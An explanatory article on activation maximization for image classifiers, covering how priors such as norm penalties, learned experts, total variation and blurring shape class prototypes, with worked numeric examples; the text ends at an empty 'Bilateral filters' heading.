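# Priors in activation maximization: how regularisation shapes class prototypes and whether they represent what a network has learned

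## Class prototypes and why the search for them needs a prior

Activation maximization is a method for studying a trained neural network. A program searches for an input that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible, and a researcher then inspects that input for clues to what the part detects. If the chosen part is the output for a class, such as "bell pepper" in a network that classifies photographs, the resulting input is called a class prototype, and researchers offer it as a picture of what the network has learned about that class. Feature visualisation is the broader term, covering such pictures for any part of a network.

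On its own, the search tends to end in coloured static that the network still classifies as a bell pepper. Nearly every version of the method therefore adds a prior, which is anything in the search that favours some inputs over others regardless of the part of the network under study. A prior can be as simple as a penalty on extreme pixel values or as elaborate as a second neural network that produces only realistic photographs. The choice of prior matters because the network and the prior both shape the finished picture, and a viewer cannot tell by looking which of them a given stalk or shadow came from.

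### What an image classifier computes

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number for each class. A neural network computes this function using units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The result is the unit's activation. The last layer has one unit per class.

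The number that a last-layer unit computes is the logit of its class, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts the logits into class probabilities. With z_c for the logit of class c and x for the image,

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat a logit as the amount of evidence that the network finds for a class, and a probability as how likely the class is once the evidence for all the classes has been weighed.

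Training sets the network's weights. A program runs labelled images through the network and measures the error in its output. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. The program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process many times. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained their classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1000 classes. On photographs outside the training set, its top prediction was wrong 39.7 per cent of the time, a good result for a single network at the time.

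### Gradient ascent on the input

Activation maximization uses the same machinery and changes a different set of numbers. The weights stay frozen. Backpropagation now runs all the way back to the image and gives, for every pixel value, how fast the chosen unit's activation would rise or fall if that value changed a little. The program then alters the image so that the activation goes up. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on input x, the bare objective is

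x* = arg max_x a(x),

which reads "the input x at which a(x) is largest", and each step of the search is

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t,

with ε a small step size that the researcher picks by trial. This is gradient ascent on the input. It finds a local peak, a point from which every small change lowers the activation, and there is no guarantee that a higher peak does not exist elsewhere.

For a class prototype, a(x) can be the logit of the class or the logarithm of its probability, and the two can give different pictures. If a network has three classes with logits 5, 4 and 3, the first class has a probability of about 67 per cent. A change to the image that lowers the other two logits to −5 without changing the first raises that probability above 99.9 per cent, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class than before. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this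 reason; they also tried the probability and found the pictures less striking. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking pictures from logits, but they note that this may simply be because softmax makes the ascent harder.

An image that maximises a class's logit may, however, fail to show what is peculiar to that class. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), points out that an image with a high logit for "hartebeest" will probably have a high one for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The impala logit can even be the higher of the two. Maximising the probability guards against this, since a high impala logit lowers the hartebeest probability. Researchers therefore have reason to maximise the logit if they want everything that counts towards a class, and the probability if they want what distinguishes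 it from similar classes.

### Why the search needs a prior

One difficulty appears even in a single first-layer unit. Before the nonlinear function, such a unit computes w·x + b, the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If w·x is positive for an image, doubling all the pixel values doubles w·x, so the response has no maximum and an unconstrained search would keep raising the contrast forever. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) avoids this by fixing the norm of the input (‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values). Among all images of norm ρ, the one that maximises w·x is ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the unit's weights. For a first-layer unit, the method therefore gives the same result as displaying the weights as an image.

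A bound on the norm is not enough in a deep network because training covers so little of the input space. CaffeNet, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues use for most of their demonstrations, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. With 256 levels per number, the number of possible images has more than 372,000 digits. A training set of about a million photographs is a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of these images. Photographs have smooth surfaces, continuous edges and neighbouring pixels of similar colour, while almost all other possible images look like static.

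The network returns logits even for images unlike any it was trained on. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the error on photographs, so it never directly constrained the logits for static, faint stripes, or a photograph with a fine grid laid over it. This does no harm as long as the network receives only photographs. But gradient ascent moves towards high activation in any kind of image, and there are so many non-photographic images that the highest activations are probably among them.

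In practice, searching without a prior does not produce recognisable images. Nguyen and colleagues show an ascent on CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output that starts from a random image and ends in high-frequency noise, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but no person would. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the effect to the gradient, which often has large components at high spatial frequencies (fine, rapidly alternating detail), whereas natural images consist mostly of low ones. If they are right, the search starts moving away from photograph-like images in its first steps. The prior steers the search towards inputs worth considering, because training does not ensure that the activation alone will do so.

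### From a noise image to a prototype

The simplest prior in common use is a penalty on the squared norm. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write the objective as

max_x log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖².

The first term is high for images that the network assigns to class c. The second subtracts the sum of the squared pixel values, multiplied by λ, the weight of the prior. Pixel values are usually differences from the average of the training data, so an image of all zeros is a blank grey.

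1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run it through the network and read off log p(c | x).
3. Backpropagate to the pixels to obtain the gradient g of log p(c | x).
4. Replace x by x + ε(g − 2λx).
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the objective no longer rises.

The term −2λx in step 4 is the gradient of the penalty. It pulls every pixel towards grey in proportion to its distance from grey, so a strong colour survives only where the gradient of the network's response is large enough to offset the pull. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty, and a very large λ gives a nearly blank image. For the first-layer unit above, we can maximise w·x − λ‖x‖² by setting its gradient, w − 2λx, to zero. This gives x = w/(2λ), so λ changes only the contrast of the image. In deep networks, which are not linear, λ can also affect which pattern the search settles on.

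Implementations differ in the details. Simonyan and colleagues started from the zero image instead of noise, and added the average training image to the result. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, maximise the logit instead of the log-probability. They start from Gaussian noise, set λ to 0.001 and take 200 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. One of their datasets is CIFAR-10, whose colour images have 32 by 32 pixels, or 3072 numbers each. Noise of that size has a squared norm of about 3072, so the penalty starts at roughly three units of logit, which is enough to affect the optimisation but hardly enough to dominate it.

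Montavon and colleagues note that this objective produces mostly grey images, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. In their demonstration on handwritten digits, the network classified such prototypes with full certainty, but the digits became sharp and realistic only when a model fitted to real data (an "expert") or a generator replaced the simple penalty.

### Prototypes, heatmaps and real images

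A class prototype differs from the heatmaps that often accompany a classifier's decisions, though the two are easily confused. Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a person can make sense of. A prototype is an interpretation of the class as a whole. In their definition, an explanation is the collection of features that contributed to a decision on one example. A heatmap that marks which pixels in a photograph of a boat support the answer "boat" is an explanation.

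Heatmaps and class pictures are computed in similar ways. Simonyan and colleagues introduced both for image classifiers in the same paper, and built both from the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. They make a heatmap, which they call a saliency map, by taking a real photograph, backpropagating once, and colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient. They make a class picture by following the gradient for many steps, without using a photograph. A heatmap doesn't need the kind of prior discussed here because the photograph is real and never changes. But it shows only where something in that photograph mattered, not what about the place mattered or whether it would matter in other images.

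The terminology is inconsistent. Olah and colleagues note that heatmap methods have also been called "feature visualization". Conversely, in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025), Miao and Matveev apply activation maximization to a network that classifies lung ultrasound scans and call the results "sensitivity heatmap images". They compare these with maps from Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap technique, and find that the two agree on the medically relevant signs, such as the evenly spaced horizontal lines of healthy lungs, but that Grad-CAM marks broader areas. They base this on their own reading of a few images and give no counts.

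A much simpler way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large set of real images, which are realistic by construction, through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw problems in deciding how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image was responsible. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch may be driving it. An optimised image can separate the two, since nothing in the search favours adding a branch that doesn't increase the activation. Olah and colleagues grant that real images have the clear advantage of showing variety, including inputs that activate the unit only moderately, while a search usually returns a single extreme case.

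### Origin and present use

Neuroscientists used a similar method in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks, using gradient ascent instead of a set of test images, and named the method activation maximization. Their networks were small by later standards and had been trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they started from nine random images and rescaled each image to the average norm of the data after every step. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of its input and could have had many separate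 peaks.

They also tried a tighter constraint for the digits, keeping every pixel value within the range found in real digits, and judged the results worse. They wanted something that looked like a filter and saw no need for it to be a possible digit.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximization to the class outputs of a large image classifier. They produced the first class prototypes for a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Because the network had learned from labelled images, they already knew which output unit belonged to which class. Earlier work on a network trained without labels had needed a separate annotated set of images to find the right unit.

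The method is still used, sometimes without anyone looking at the resulting image. Ukaye and colleagues apply it to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Their server runs the ascent on each party's model for each class and records only the final logit, which they expect to be high if the model was trained on many examples of that class. A squared-norm penalty is enough for this purpose because it only has to keep the pixel values from growing without limit.

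In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made prototypes for a vision transformer that classifies nine kinds of colorectal tissue. They maximised each class's logit over 8192 steps, representing the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels to limit fine noise. Four pathologists then labelled real tissue patches and prototypes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.75 for the real patches and 0.31 for the prototypes. They could still easily recognise fat tissue and clusters of lymphocytes in the prototypes, but not smooth muscle or the connective tissue around tumours.

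Gustav and colleagues attribute that confusion to the similarity of the two tissues, which share a staining colour and spindle-shaped cells. Similarity is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same four people agreed much better on real patches of the same nine tissues. Some of the drop in agreement must have come from the network or the search, but agreement among viewers cannot distinguish between the two.

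## Deciding what the prototype is for

The pathologists' weak agreement about tissue prototypes is a defect if the prototypes were meant to look like ordinary tissue, which a pathologist should recognise easily. If they were meant to show whatever drives the network's output highest, weak agreement isn't necessarily a defect, because such pictures need not be easy to recognise.

Researchers usually call a prototype "representative" of its class, which can mean at least three things. The prototype may be representative of the class's data, so that real members of the class resemble it. A biologist whose network reliably separates two types of cell may want such a prototype to learn how the types differ, using the network only as a means of studying the cells.

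A prototype may also represent the inputs that activate the network most strongly, whether or not they are realistic. This suits someone who wants to know how the network could fail on strange or adversarial inputs. Such a prototype will often be unrecognisable, which *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a mismatch between what activates the network most strongly and what makes sense to a person.

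Finally, a prototype may be representative of what the network uses on real inputs, meaning that it shows the features that change the network's output. Before a hospital relies on a skin lesion classifier, for example, it needs to know whether the network responds to the lesion or to the dermatologist's ruler beside it. A prototype can be representative in one of these senses but not in the others. CaffeNet's "bell pepper" prototype, which looks like static, is representative of what the network responds to strongly but not of peppers.

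### The expert objective

For a prototype of the class's data, Montavon and colleagues replace the squared-norm penalty with an expert. This is a probability density p(x) fitted to data, which is high where real inputs are common and low where they are rare. The objective becomes

max_x log p(c | x) + log p(x).

The new second term favours inputs that resemble the data, whatever their class. Bayes' rule shows what the sum amounts to. The product p(c | x) p(x) is the joint density of the input and the class, and so is p(x | c) p(c). Taking logarithms gives

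log p(c | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c).

The last term is the logarithm of how common the class is. It does not depend on x, so it does not affect which input scores highest. The search therefore finds the input with the highest p(x | c), the most likely input within the class.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) uses the same decomposition to describe older versions of activation maximization. A search without a prior behaves as if p(x) were uniform. A squared-norm penalty corresponds to a Gaussian centred on the blank image, because the logarithm of a Gaussian with variance v is −‖x‖²/(2v) plus a constant. The penalty in the earlier objective was therefore already a very crude expert.

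Montavon and colleagues add that the result holds "up to modeling errors", and these errors matter a good deal. The network supplies only an estimate of p(c | x), and the expert only an estimate of p(x). What the search really maximises is

log p(x | c) + log p(c) + e_net(x) + e_prior(x),

where e_net(x) is the network's estimate of log p(c | x) minus the true value, and e_prior(x) is the corresponding error of the expert. A search for a maximum is drawn to inputs where these errors are large and positive. To learn about the class, a researcher wants both errors to be negligible. To find out what is wrong with the network, the researcher wants e_net(x) to show.

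The derivation also requires the log-probability of the class, not the logit. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues recommend the log-probability for this reason, and offer an explanation for the poor pictures others had obtained by maximising the probability itself. The gradient of the probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so it almost vanishes when the network assigns the starting image a probability near zero. Maximising the log-probability instead removes that factor from the gradient.

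Even with perfect models, the most likely input need not be a typical one. Consider a Gaussian with unit variance in each of CaffeNet's 154,587 pixel values. Its most likely point is its centre, a blank image, yet random draws from it lie about 393 units from the centre (the square root of 154,587) and practically never near it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to single optimised images on these grounds. They propose to draw many images from a distribution proportional to

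p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where s(x) is the response under study and β sets how much it counts. Among all distributions with the same average response, this is the one closest to the distribution of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If s(x) is log p(c | x) and β is 1, it is exactly p(x | c), and the draws are members of the class instead of its peak.

### From an absent expert to an overfitted one

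Montavon and colleagues illustrate the effect of the expert with a cartoon of four cases. In the first, the expert is coarse or, as an earlier version of their tutorial puts it, "simply absent". The density is then flat or nearly flat, and the search just maximises the network's class probability. A slightly underfitted expert, in their example one that only favours natural colours, excludes some unnatural inputs, and the network determines the rest. Penalties on high-frequency noise also count as underfitted experts, since they match only the local statistics of photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey.

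If the expert is well fitted, p(x) is close to the true density and the derivation above applies. An overfitted expert has sharp peaks at particular data points and falls steeply between them. Differences in log p(x) are then so much larger than differences in log p(c | x) that the search effectively maximises p(x) alone.

Their advice depends on the purpose. A researcher validating a network should above all avoid overfitting the expert, because an overfitted expert could hide the network's failures. A slightly underfitted one can be good enough. A researcher who wants to learn about a concept that the network predicts correctly should focus on preventing underfitting, because otherwise the search may find a peak of p(c | x) far from any data, and the prototype would not represent the concept.

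*What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017) repeats the four cases and the advice for medical AI, without testing either. The condition "predicts correctly" needs some care in medicine because, as Montavon and colleagues themselves warn, high accuracy on test images can come from artefacts in the data. For example, a network that recognises malignant lesions by the ruler beside them predicts correctly as long as the rulers are there.

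The advice also helps with a disagreement about learned priors. *Feature Visualization* warns that a learned prior may make it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) acknowledges the difficulty but questions whether it is a real concern, since the prior could be seen as supplying more realistic and meaningful features. That is a reasonable reply for the biologist who wants to see a typical cell, but it does not help someone validating the network, who needs to know whether the network contributed those features.

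### A one-dimensional example

The four cases are easiest to compare when the input is a single number. Suppose that members of class A follow a Gaussian with mean +2 and variance 1, that members of class B follow one with mean −2 and variance 1, and that the classes are equally common. The correct probability of A is then

p(A | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)),

the sigmoid of 4x. Let the network compute exactly this, so that it has nothing wrong with it yet.

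Without an expert, the prototype of A diverges to infinity, because a larger x always makes A slightly more probable. The prototype is then far from every member of the class.

The simplest expert is a single Gaussian fitted to all the data, with mean 0 and variance 5. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each class and 4 from the distance between the classes. The search now maximises log p(A | x) − x²/10 and stops near 0.80. The network assigns A a probability of about 96 per cent at that point, but nearly nine in ten members of A have higher values. The expert pulls the prototype towards the midpoint between the classes, where there is little data.

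When the expert is the true density, the prototype is at 2, the centre of class A, which agrees with the derivation. Using the logit in the objective would move the prototype away from the centre. For example, if the network computes its probability from the logits 2x for A and −2x for B, adding the true log-density to the logit of A puts the prototype at 4, two standard deviations above the centre.

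For the overfitted case, suppose the training set has four members of A, at 1.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.9, and four of B, at −3.5, −2.6, −1.9 and −1.2. The expert places a narrow Gaussian bump, or kernel, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each point. The bumps at 2.3 and 2.4 overlap to form the highest peak, so the prototype is at 2.35. The network only rules out the negative side. If the training point at 2.3 had been at 1.2 instead, the prototype would be at 1.15.

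A value of 2.35 is ordinary for class A, so nothing about this prototype looks wrong. Checking whether prototypes look realistic therefore won't reveal that an expert is overfitted.

If the kernels shrink to zero width, only the eight training points remain possible, and the search returns 2.9, the one with the strongest response. This is the search over real images described earlier. *DORA* (2022) treats it as a form of activation maximization and calls it "data-aware", in contrast to the "data-agnostic" synthesis of an input.

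### What happens to a fault

Now suppose the network also answers A, with near certainty, whenever x is below −6. Only about one in 32,000 members of B lies there, so an ordinary test set would probably miss the fault. A researcher might hope to find such a fault by activation maximization.

An expert penalises the search for moving to −6. The penalty is the drop in log p(x) from the expert's highest point to −6, measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3000.

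| Expert | Prototype of A | Cost of reaching the fault (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | runs to infinity | 0 |
| One Gaussian, variance 5 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| True density | 2.00 | 8 |
| Narrow kernels on the training points | 2.35 | about 313 |

The penalty is 6²/10, or 3.6 nats, for the single Gaussian and 4²/2, or 8 nats, for the true density, because −6 lies four standard deviations from the centre of B. For the kernels, the nearest training point is at −3.5, which is 25 kernel widths away, so the penalty is 25²/2, or 312.5 nats. The overlap at the highest peak adds about half a nat.

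The closer the expert is to the data, the better it hides the network's fault, and even a perfect expert hides it. At −6, the true log p(x | A) is 32 nats below its peak. The correct log p(A | x) there is −24, but the faulty network gives almost 0, so e_net is about +24. This error makes up 24 of the 32 nats, so the score at −6 is still about 8 nats below the peak.

With no expert, a search that starts at −7 stays there and finds the fault. With any of the three experts, the fault scores worse than the ordinary prototype. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, and the ordinary prototype is already within 0.05 of that ceiling, so the fault has no way to make up even 3.6 nats. (A logit has no ceiling, so a fault with a high enough logit could still win.)

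The fault may still survive as a lower, separate peak. Suppose the network's log-probability for A falls evenly from 0 at −6 to −22 at −5.5, a slope of 44 nats per unit. At −6, the log-density of the single Gaussian rises towards the data with a slope of only 1.2, and that of the true density with a slope of 4. Both are too shallow to move a search that started below −6 past the drop, so a researcher who runs many searches and looks at every result will still see the fault. The kernels give a slope of 250, which is steep enough to remove the peak.

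### Fit and weight

So far the expert has entered the objective at full strength. In practice researchers multiply it by a weight:

max_x log p(c | x) + λ log p(x).

Only a prior weight of λ = 1 gives the most likely input of the class. The weight determines how much the prior counts, not how well the prior fits the data.

For a single Gaussian prior, dividing the weight λ by ten has the same effect as multiplying the variance by ten, so the two are easy to confuse. In the example, weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 put the prototype at 1.76, 1.26, 0.80 and 0.37. A weight of about 0.0034 would put it at 2, but someone could choose that weight for that reason only if they already knew the answer.

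Better-fitted experts behave differently. If we cut the weight of the true density from 1 to 0.01, the prototype moves only from 2.00 to 2.09. The same cut to the narrow kernels leaves the prototype at 2.35 but lowers the penalty for reaching the fault from 313 nats to about 3. Changing the weight flattens or sharpens a density but leaves its peaks where they are. A low weight can therefore make faults easier to reach under an overfitted expert, but it cannot correct a prototype that lies on a peak produced by chance in the training set.

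Nguyen, Clune and colleagues give the prior and class terms separate multipliers in each step of their search, and report that this works better than a shared one. Their best version uses 0.00001 for the prior and 1 for the class. The prior still mattered at that setting, because they searched over the codes of a generator, which restricts the images whatever the multipliers are. Raising the prior's multiplier made the images generic instead of specific to the class. In the example, the single Gaussian with a weight of 10 has a similar effect. It pulls the prototype towards 0, where the network cannot distinguish A from B.

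The word "overfitting" also causes confusion, because it has two senses that call for opposite changes to the prior. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximises features inside an image classifier, using separately weighted squared-norm and smoothness penalties. He also shifts, scales and rotates the image at random before each step, and writes that these transformations "prevent overfitting to high-frequency artifacts". Here the image overfits to peculiarities of the network. In the terms of Montavon and colleagues, this happens when the prior is underfitted, and the remedy is a better-fitted or heavier prior. They use "overfitted" for an expert that follows its data too closely, and the remedy is to loosen the prior.

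### Three priors on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues compare three priors on a three-layer network that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The simplest penalises λ‖x − x̄‖², the squared distance from the average image x̄ of the digit in question. Another is an expert called a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, with

log p(x) = Σ_j log(1 + exp(w_j·x + b_j)) − λ‖x‖² + constant.

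One prior keeps the squared-norm penalty and adds a reward for each pattern w_j, learned from the data, that the image contains. The remaining prior is a generator, combined with a penalty on the distance between its input code and the average code for the digit.

The network classified all the prototypes with full confidence, so that score gave no reason to prefer the sharper digits from the expert and the generator. Montavon and colleagues show the images but do not measure how realistic they are.

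The comparison is uneven because two of the priors already contain information about the digit. With a large enough λ, the first prior would return the average "3" for any network, and the generator's penalty also pulls towards a typical "3". Only the restricted Boltzmann machine models digits in general, so its prototype must be a "3" because of the network, though the sharp strokes could still come from the Boltzmann machine.

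Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 100 internal features of an image network called DINOv3. Their prior is a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. They tuned each method to reach similar activations, then had four people rate sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept. Their method scored 2.92 on average, against 1.92 for a version of activation maximization called MACO. Two language models gave similar ratings. This is good evidence that a prior close to natural images makes the pictures easier to read at the same level of activation. But the raters could not check whether the concept they saw was the one the network responds to.

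### Realistic features that the network ignores

A well-fitted expert can also add things to a prototype that the network does not use. In a version of the example with two numbers per input, class A is centred on (2, 2), class B is centred on (−2, −2), and the network uses only the first number. With the true density as expert, the prototype of A is at (2, 2) to within a hundredth. Its second number is 2 because members of A usually have a second number near 2, and it would be 2 for any network that separates the classes by the first number alone. With a squared-norm penalty equivalent to a variance of 5, the prototype is at (0.80, 0). The zero correctly reflects that the network ignores the second number, but neither number is now typical of the class.

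A prior fitted closely to photographs favours images with a branch even if the network does not respond to it, since birds in photographs often sit on branches. This weakens the advantage that optimised images have over real ones in separating a bird from its branch. *Feature Visualization* describes this trade-off, in which weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but produces images with less connection to real use, while strong regularisation gives more realistic examples but risks bringing those correlations back.

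A coarse prior still doesn't reliably show what the network uses on real inputs. In the one-dimensional example, a search without an expert can end in the fault below −6, which affects almost no real input. But a researcher can't discard everything that looks unnatural either. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier work in which networks generalised well by using textures, colour statistics and high-frequency patterns that people might not recognise. Fine grain in a prototype may therefore be an accident of the search, or it may be something the network relies on in photographs.

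*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) treats regularisation as an interpretation made before anyone looks at the picture, because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that affects the network's output but does not look natural. If a network relies on such evidence, the most readable picture could omit the feature that determines its output.

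## Choosing a prior written by hand

Researchers write many priors by hand, as a formula or a short processing step, without fitting a model to data. In Montavon and colleagues' terms, these priors are underfitted experts. They rule out little, so they hide little of what the network contributes, but each suppresses something that real photographs contain. Someone who sees no fur in a prototype of a dog needs to know whether the prior would have allowed fur before concluding that the network hasn't learned it.

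*Feature Visualization* places the common methods on a spectrum of strength, with penalties on fine detail near the weak end and random transformations further along. Most of them can enter the search in two ways. A researcher can subtract a penalty from the objective, as with the squared norm earlier, or can alter the image directly after each step. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, take the direct route and write the update as

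x ← r(x + η ∂a(x)/∂x),

where η is the step size and r is any operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This form is more general, because some useful operations, such as setting the faintest half of the pixels to zero, are not the gradient of any penalty.

### The squared norm

The squared-norm penalty, written as an operation, is r(x) = (1 − θ)x, the proportional pull towards grey described earlier. The only assumption behind it is that pixel values stay close to their average. It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture but also weakens genuine strong contrast and saturated colour.

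The effect depends heavily on θ. If the gradient g stayed constant, the image would settle at ηg(1 − θ)/θ, where the shrinking cancels each new step. Yosinski and colleagues use θ = 0.0001 in one of their preferred settings and 0.3 in another, so the image could grow to about 10,000 and 2.3 times ηg, respectively. They also show that the search fails if the decay is too strong.

Penalising a higher power of the pixel values has little effect on ordinary colours. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) sum the sixth powers of the pixel values instead of the squares. They used this penalty to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal activations, a related problem that needs the same kind of prior. A pixel halfway to the limit of the normal range receives 1/64 of the penalty of a pixel at the limit, compared with a quarter under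 the squared norm, so the penalty is mild inside the range and steep beyond it.

Neither version stops the search from filling the background. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so even pixels far from the object form faint patterns that raise the activation slightly. Yosinski and colleagues remove these patterns by setting to zero the pixels with the smallest values, or those that contribute least to the activation. They estimate a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient and summing over the three colours. One of their settings zeroes 90 per cent of the pixels this way, which leaves a sparse outline of the most important regions but would also remove weak evidence spread over a wide area, such as the water around a ship.

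### Total variation

The squared norm ignores the arrangement of the pixels. If we shuffle a photograph's pixels into static, its norm stays the same. Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbours and so penalises static much more than a smooth picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi write it as

R(x) = Σ_{i,j} ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^{β/2},

where i and j number the rows and columns. The exponent β matters a great deal. With β = 1, this is total variation in the usual sense. With β = 2, it is simply the sum of the squared differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, concede in a footnote that they had earlier called the squared version total variation although it is really a quadratic norm. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* uses the name for the sum of absolute differences between neighbours,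 which is close to the case β = 1.

Three greyscale images of 4 by 4 pixels, with values from 0 to 3, show the difference. The first has a sharp edge, and each of its rows is 0, 0, 3, 3. The second is a ramp, and each of its rows is 0, 1, 2, 3. The third is a checkerboard that alternates between 0 and 3 in both directions.

| Image | Squared norm (about the mean) | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
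|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| Gradual ramp | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Checkerboard | 36 | 72 | 216 |

The edge has one jump of 3 in each of its four rows, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 in the absolute form and 4 × 9 = 36 in the squared form. The ramp has three steps of 1 per row, which gives 12 in both. The checkerboard has 24 pairs of neighbours that differ by 3. (The formula with β = 1 gives the same 12 for the edge and the ramp, but about 56 for the checkerboard, because it combines the horizontal and vertical differences at each pixel under a square root.)

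The squared norm gives the edge and the checkerboard the same penalty, while both forms of total variation penalise the checkerboard more. In the absolute form, an edge has the same penalty as a ramp between the same two values, so softening the edge doesn't reduce the penalty. In the squared form, the edge's penalty is three times the ramp's, so the search will blur edges unless the network responds strongly to their sharpness.

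The absolute form has its own defect, because it penalises an isolated spike less than a softened one. A single pixel of value 3 on a background of 0 differs by 3 from each of its four neighbours, so the absolute penalty is 12. If we soften the spike by raising those neighbours to 1, the absolute penalty rises to 20, while the squared penalty falls from 36 to 28. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw such spikes in their reconstructions with β = 1, and attributed them to the interaction between the penalty and the layers that keep only some positions of the image. An exponent below 1 fits the statistics of photographs better but makes the spikes worse. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the image looked washed out.

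Total variation is still used, with very small weights. *VITAL* (2025), whose method matches the internal activations of real images, adds total-variation and norm penalties with weights of 0.00001 for some of its class pictures. Even at that weight, a penalty can affect the picture if it sums over all 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image.

### Blurring the image or the gradient

Blurring the image after each step has almost the same effect as the squared form of total variation. Along one row, a gradient step on that penalty changes pixel x_i to

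x_i + 2ελ(x_{i−1} + x_{i+1} − 2x_i).

If 2ελ is a quarter, the new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour, which is a small blur. The edge 0, 0, 3, 3 becomes 0, 0.75, 2.25, 3, and every interior value of the checkerboard becomes 1.5.

In Fourier terms, any image is a sum of waves of different lengths and directions, and a blur weakens the short waves most. A Gaussian blur with a width of σ pixels multiplies a wave of length L pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/L²). With σ = 1, it keeps about 93 per cent of a 16-pixel wave but less than 1 per cent of a 2-pixel wave, the finest that the pixels can hold. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as a squared-norm penalty applied to each wave separately, with a weight that grows with its frequency. Blurring therefore penalises fine detail more than coarse detail, while the ordinary squared norm penalises both equally. It removes the high-frequency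 static that an unrestrained search produces, but also real edges, hairs and grain at the same frequencies.

Yosinski and colleagues blur only every fourth step to save computation. They lose little, because repeated small blurs combine into a larger one. Ten blurs of width 1 equal a single blur of width 3.2.

Weakening the blur as the search proceeds can recover some of the lost edges. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that a shrinking blur, combined with random shifts of the image, works as well as total variation. The strong early blur leads the search to pictures with more overall structure, and the weak late blur lets sharp detail form on top.

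In 2015, Audun Øygard introduced a different remedy, which blurs the gradient instead of the image. The update becomes x + ε blur(g). This slows the growth of high-frequency patterns without limiting their strength. Suppose the gradient for the 2-pixel wave stays constant. If we blur the image with σ = 1 after every step, the wave never exceeds 1 per cent of a single step, however long we run the search. If we blur the gradient instead, the wave grows at 0.7 per cent of its unblurred rate. It then needs 139 steps to grow as much as it would have in one, but it can still become as strong as the network's response will make it.

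Gradient blurring suppresses patterns that the gradient reinforces only briefly. An edge that raises the activation throughout the search can remain in the image, and so can a high-frequency flaw if the network responds to it consistently enough.

### Bilateral filters

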